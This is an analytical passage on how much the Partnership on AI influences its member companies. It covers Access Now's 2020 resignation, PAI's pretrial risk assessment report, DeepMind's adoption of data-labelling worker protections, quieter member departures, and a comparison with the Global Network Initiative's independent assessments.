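The order of events makes it hard to credit PAI with the practices that developers adopted. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic published its first safety framework that September. Five companies with members in PAI's working group had already promised the White House that they would test new models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that, shortly before the November summit, Britain was also encouraging frontier companies to publish their safety policies.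 PAI may have helped these companies agree on wording, but it was partly writing down what they already did.

Other specialists have read and cited PAI's work. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) described the Guidance as advising against open release of the most capable models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the July 2024 analysis in its references. PAI also helped draft the EU code, along with hundreds of other participants, but no provision is known to come from PAI.

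A developer publishing a pre-systems card would be better evidence of PAI's influence, because the card was a distinctive part of PAI's text and companies were not already publishing them.

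## Membership, departures and the Partnership's influence on member companies

Developers have adopted much of what PAI recommends, often for their own reasons. PAI's influence on its members depends on what it can do when a company doesn't want to follow its advice. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Means | What PAI has | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions of entry** | An application, the board's approval and, for companies, a yearly contribution | No publicly known rejection of a company |
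| **Tenets** | Eight principles that members "endeavor to uphold" | No known case of PAI holding a company to them |
| **Shared drafting** | Working groups, steering committees and workshops | Constant |
| **Public pledges** | Named supporters of the synthetic media framework | 18 organisations, none of which had to adopt its practices |
| **Case reporting** | Supporters' accounts of using that framework, and a few pilot projects | One round of cases from each supporter, now finished |
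| **Publicity** | Reviews of what model providers disclose | A 2026 review of 13 providers, with ratings for groups of companies |
| **Expulsion** | No published procedure | No known case |

Companies make no legally binding promises when they join PAI, as The Verge (2018) reported. When PAI was founded, Quartz noted that it was unclear what would happen if a member violated the group's ethics, and it is still unclear. One tenet commits members to opposing uses of AI that would violate human rights. Access Now thinks face recognition for mass surveillance is such a use, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of face recognition while they belonged to PAI. The tenets don't give anyone the power to settle a dispute like this.

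PAI also makes little use of publicity. Seven of the 13 providers that Smith lists in the 2026 review were Partners, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, but PAI's summary rated only "practice leaders" and "the rest of the field", which spares individual companies embarrassment. Other organisations assess companies individually. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies, five of them Partners. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives each company separate recommendations and says their safety frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because some lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. The institute is also a Partner, so membership evidently doesn't prevent a nonprofit from criticising companies by name.

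PAI has much to lose from a quarrel with its corporate members. They supplied 53 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), and it needs their staff to help write its guidance. It therefore relies mainly on persuasion to influence them, and Access Now concluded in 2020 that persuasion wasn't working.

### Access Now joins and leaves

Access Now joined PAI in about 2019. In its announcement, it looked forward to helping "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It called ethical principles only a first step, which governments would have to back with binding safeguards. It also wanted a balanced mix of business and civil society representatives. PAI had no enforcement powers, so at least the hope of enforcing accountability was unrealistic from the start.

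Access Now resigned from PAI on 13 October 2020. In its letter to PAI's leaders, it wrote that it had learned from its peers and did not take the decision lightly, but it made three complaints.

One reason Access Now gave for leaving was that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in PAI. Its letter gave no examples or figures. More than half of PAI's members were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups at the time, but outsiders can't tell from the membership list whether Access Now was right, because a majority of members doesn't guarantee influence over a document, especially when small organisations struggle to spare staff for meetings.

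It also complained that PAI had not changed the attitude of member companies or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. This complaint was based on about a year inside the organisation and covered companies' general behaviour as well as their response to particular documents.

The last complaint was that PAI's members disagreed too much for its publications to be of much use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now supported human rights impact assessments and "red lines", meaning uses of AI that should be off limits. It wanted a complete ban on face recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. PAI had produced an educational resource on face recognition earlier that year but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

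Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, replied in VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She expected its work with companies to produce results over the following year, and said some had already made "incremental choices" because of PAI. Her example was Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. She mentioned PAI's work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved. On face recognition, she said PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact and was not always in the best position to take a stance.

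Her point about time was fair, since a year is short for changing a large company's policies, but her evidence was weak. Facebook had commissioned the deepfake contest's dataset and paid for much of the project, so its participation hardly shows that PAI changed the company's mind. Nobody outside PAI could check the unnamed examples.

Access Now's letter raises the questions of whether PAI has any effect on companies and whether a body that seeks consensus can recommend a prohibition. Evidence on the first would come from what companies did after working with PAI, and evidence on the second from what PAI is able to publish. The answers could differ, because PAI could persuade companies to treat workers better without ever supporting a ban, or call for a ban that every company ignored.

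Face recognition policy changed in 2020, mostly through pressure from outside PAI. In June, during large protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling the technology to police. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all PAI members then, had led or supported bans in cities, state legislatures and Congress, and did not need PAI's agreement to do so. Even so, a PAI statement supporting a ban would have been unusually influential because some of its members sold the technology.

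### The report on pretrial risk assessment

PAI had come much closer to recommending a prohibition in 2019. U.S. courts were increasingly using statistical tools to estimate how likely a defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again. A California bill, S.B. 10, would abolish cash bail and expand the use of such tools in deciding whom to jail before trial. PAI began work on the bill, then widened the project to the whole country.

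The Partnership on AI published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* on 26 April 2019, with suggestions or text from about 30 to 40 Partners. The report set out ten requirements covering bias, how judges and other users understand the scores, and outside scrutiny. Existing tools did not meet most of these requirements.

A central argument in the report is that a tool can be accurate without being valid. A tool is accurate if its predictions match data held back for testing, and valid if they match what is happening in the world. Suppose 10 per cent of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police arrest half of the offenders in one and a fifth in the other, giving arrest rates of 5 and 2 per cent. A tool trained on arrests would rate people in the first neighbourhood as two and a half times as risky, and it would do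 well on test data with the same distortion.

The report also questioned whether courts should base decisions about a person's liberty on the behaviour of statistically similar people. It cited *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the court ruled that risk scores could not be the decisive factor. A young, unemployed defendant with an early first arrest could receive a medium or high score for violence without having committed a violent offence.

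Supporters of the tools often compare them with human judges, who are also biased. PAI's experts widely preferred the harder test of whether the tools would do more good than other justice system reforms. A tool could improve on a biased judge and still be a worse choice than a cheaper reform that kept fewer people in jail.

An overwhelming majority of the experts PAI consulted agreed that existing tools were not ready to help decide on detention without an individual hearing. They disagreed on whether better tools might ever be acceptable for that purpose. PAI thought it might be reasonable to use a tool to release people automatically, but not to detain them automatically.

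PAI's report left room for risk assessment tools that met its requirements, so it fell short of a ban. This allowed Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation and leading supporter of pretrial risk assessment, to agree with PAI's principles within days, in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). But PAI's Alice Xiang told VentureBeat that no available tool met the requirements, so a court that followed the report strictly would have had to improve its current tool or stop using it.

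In 2020 PAI showed that a multistakeholder organisation can oppose a particular use of AI outright. The US Bureau of Prisons was using an algorithm called PATTERN to help decide which prisoners to release early during the pandemic, and PAI published a paper whose title ended with "Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used".

### The view from the MIT Media Lab

Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had seen the Partnership's criminal justice work from the inside and was unimpressed. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted voluntary ethics to avoid enforceable restrictions on their products. In Ochigame's account, the companies could accept moderate rules requiring technical adjustments, or no regulation at all, but resisted laws that would ban a profitable use.

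The Media Lab was a PAI member. In November 2018, PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on S.B. 10 for California's Judicial Council. Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft. They opposed risk assessment in pretrial detention altogether and thought a list of technical requirements would make it look like a problem that better data could solve. They also feared that the presence of universities and groups such as the ACLU made PAI's recommendations look more independent than they were.

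The four urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to leave PAI. Ochigame proposed that academic and nonprofit members quit publicly and form their own alliance. Ito shared some of their concerns and wrote to a hedge fund executive that PAI's members "water down stuff we try to say". The lab nevertheless stayed in PAI. In January 2019, according to Ochigame, Ito discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing" with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and PAI's founding co-chair. Neither man gave The Intercept a comment.

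Ochigame's account is valuable because it quotes emails from the time, though it comes from one side of the dispute. One colleague's claim that no nonprofit had any power in PAI was too strong, since nonprofits held half of the board seats. The objections also led PAI to add to the text that many experts thought nobody could justly be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and explained it convincingly by pointing out that none of the major companies in PAI sold pretrial risk assessment tools.

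The same companies did sell face recognition, and PAI took no position on it. The three cases suggest that consensus can produce a prohibition when no powerful member would lose much by it. PATTERN fits this explanation because it was a government tool. But three cases are too few to establish a rule, and PAI may have had other reasons for its choices. PAI's procedure does not require unanimity, so it could have published a recommendation against face recognition over the objections of Amazon and Microsoft, but doing so would have risked its relationship with both.

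The 2019 report shows that PAI could publish strong criticism, but it is poor evidence of influence on member companies because the people who had to act on that criticism were mainly legislators, courts and the makers of the tools.

### DeepMind and the people who label data

The best evidence that PAI changed a member's conduct concerns data enrichment, the work of labelling and cleaning data and checking the output of AI systems. Companies often hire people for this work through online platforms, where pay can be low and workers have little protection. PAI held workshops on the subject in 2020 and published recommendations in 2021. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) describes how DeepMind then put the recommendations into practice.

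DeepMind had an ethics committee for experiments on human participants, but the committee's rules did not fit paid labelling work. Under those rules, participants must be free to leave an experiment, and their pay can't depend on completing a task successfully. More of DeepMind's projects needed data workers, and its researchers wanted to know how to treat them. There was no standard practice to follow, so the company turned to PAI's paper.

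PAI and DeepMind staff drafted new rules together, tested them with two research teams and introduced them across the company. They fitted the main guidelines onto two pages because researchers were unlikely to use a long document. Before launching a project, researchers now had to run a small pilot, choose suitable workers, and give them instructions that had been checked and a way to communicate. They also had to pay every worker above the local living wage.

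Several of the rules were unusually firm for something that began as voluntary guidance:

- Reviewers from five DeepMind teams, including its lawyers and ethics researchers, would examine each labelling project. A research team could ask for exceptions to some guidelines, but not to the living wage or to workers' right to contact the researchers.
- Researchers could not reject large batches of work without a reason. On many platforms, such rejections cost workers their pay and lower their ratings.
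- DeepMind would pay people for their time unless there was clear evidence of fraud, and would use suppliers only in regions where workers received cash instead of vouchers.

The wage rule was hard to apply because some platforms disclose only a worker's country. DeepMind let researchers use the national average living wage when they had nothing more exact. If the living wage averages $5 an hour across a country but is $7 in the capital, a worker in the capital could receive slightly more than $5 and still earn too little to live on. Jindal acknowledged the problem, which DeepMind would have to raise with the platforms.

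DeepMind confirmed the changes in *Best practices for data enrichment* (Paterson and Hawkins, 2022) and reported that the new process had made approvals more efficient and improved workers' experience. The researchers' feedback supports the first claim better than the second, because neither account reports what workers earned before and after the changes. Both accounts also came from organisations that had worked on the project.

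Still, DeepMind did much more than cite a PAI document. It adopted several specific recommendations that PAI had already made, and both organisations described the resulting rules. This case disproves the claim that PAI never influences its members, but it doesn't contradict what Access Now had seen, because it happened two years after Access Now left.

DeepMind sought advice and expected to benefit from better data and fewer delays, so its case does not show that PAI can influence an unwilling company. Some DeepMind researchers worried about the cost and time, but the company's leaders concluded that the process would save money and time in the long run. Other companies may have followed DeepMind's example, but they have published too little about the labour behind their data for the public to tell.

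PAI can also influence members by bringing them together. In its ten-year timeline, PAI credits conversations at a 2019 meeting of Partners with inspiring C2PA, the standard for recording where media comes from. The claim is plausible, since Microsoft was a Partner and later helped develop the standard. But Adobe, another leading developer, was not on PAI's list of Partners in January 2020, so the meeting was probably only one of C2PA's origins.

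### Baidu and the quieter departures

Baidu, which runs China's biggest search engine, joined PAI in October 2018 as its first Chinese member and had left by June 2020. Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) includes a Wired passage in which Lyons said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021. Baidu said it was discussing renewal.

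Membership cost little for a company of Baidu's size. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) estimated that corporate members each paid in the low to mid six figures. Even $500,000 would have been about 0.003 per cent of Baidu's $15.4 billion revenue in 2019. A company cutting costs in a pandemic may still drop a small optional expense. Worsening relations between the United States and China are another possible explanation for its departure, and an analyst at Eurasia Group told Wired that China and AI had become a "hot potato" after Baidu joined. Neither Baidu nor PAI gave politics as the reason. Baidu was not among the Partners listed in PAI's 2025 annual report.

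Most departures have attracted no attention. Of the 23 companies that the Partnership on AI listed in January 2020, only ten appear in the 2025 report: the six that first funded PAI, along with DeepMind, Intel, OpenAI and Sony. McKinsey, PayPal, Samsung, SoftBank and The New York Times are among those missing. The companies with the most influence over AI have mostly stayed.

Several human rights groups have disappeared from the lists too. Human Rights Watch, which joined in 2017, was missing by January 2020, before Access Now resigned. Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were on the 2020 list but not the 2025 one. No public explanation from any of the three is known, so it would be wrong to count their absences as protests. The lists may have gaps. Salesforce is missing from the 2025 list, although the same report quotes a Salesforce executive praising the company's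 collaboration on a PAI steering committee.

Other critics of the industry, such as the ACLU, the AI Now Institute, Article 19 and WITNESS, were still Partners in 2025. The ACLU campaigned for bans elsewhere while remaining a member. Access Now said it wanted its staff to concentrate instead on governments that were becoming more willing to ban the technology.

### What the Global Network Initiative does differently

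The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is a useful comparison because, like the Partnership, it brings together companies, civil society groups and academics, and Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to both. GNI also includes investors. Its 22 original members founded it in 2008 to protect freedom of expression and privacy, particularly when governments ask technology companies to censor material or hand over user data.

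The Global Network Initiative (GNI) requires its member companies to undergo an independent assessment every two to three years. According to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, an accredited assessor first examines a company's policies and internal procedures. The assessor then studies particular cases, such as how the company handled a government's demand for data, to check whether it followed those procedures. Assessors must be independent of the company and can't take a job there for 12 months afterwards.

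The company can correct factual errors and suggest redactions before GNI's members see the assessor's report. A group of members then makes an initial decision on whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow GNI's principles and is improving over time. *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025) explains that GNI introduced this step to involve more of its members. The board, which includes all four kinds of member, makes the final decision. If a company fails, the board can demand corrections, place it under special review and eventually end its membership.

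These powers make GNI more demanding than PAI, but its results need to be read carefully. GNI found all three companies compliant in its first round and all five in its second, which ended in 2016. "Compliant" meant only that they were making good-faith efforts and improving. GNI can't check all the thousands of government requests that a large company receives each year. Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that companies in the first round also restricted what assessors could see by claiming legal privilege. Most cases in the public reports are anonymous.

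Access Now nevertheless valued the process, and recognised GNI's "sector-leading efforts" in *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. It was therefore not rejecting all cooperation with companies when it later complained about PAI. An assessment requires a company to give civil society groups evidence, even if the public sees only part of it.

GNI's subject is easier in one respect, because a company and a human rights group may both want to resist a government's demand for a user's messages, whereas PAI often has to ask companies to limit their own products. PAI's subject is also much broader, so an assessor would struggle to decide whether a company had done enough to meet the first tenet's aim to "benefit and empower as many people as possible".

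PAI could start by checking whether companies follow its more precise recommendations. An assessor could compare a sample of DeepMind's payments with the living wage where each worker lived, or check whether a social media platform reads the common signals in AI-generated images. PAI's planned progress hub and annual report will instead rely on what organisations record about themselves. PAI has not announced that anyone will inspect companies' internal files, and Partners are helping to fund the work.
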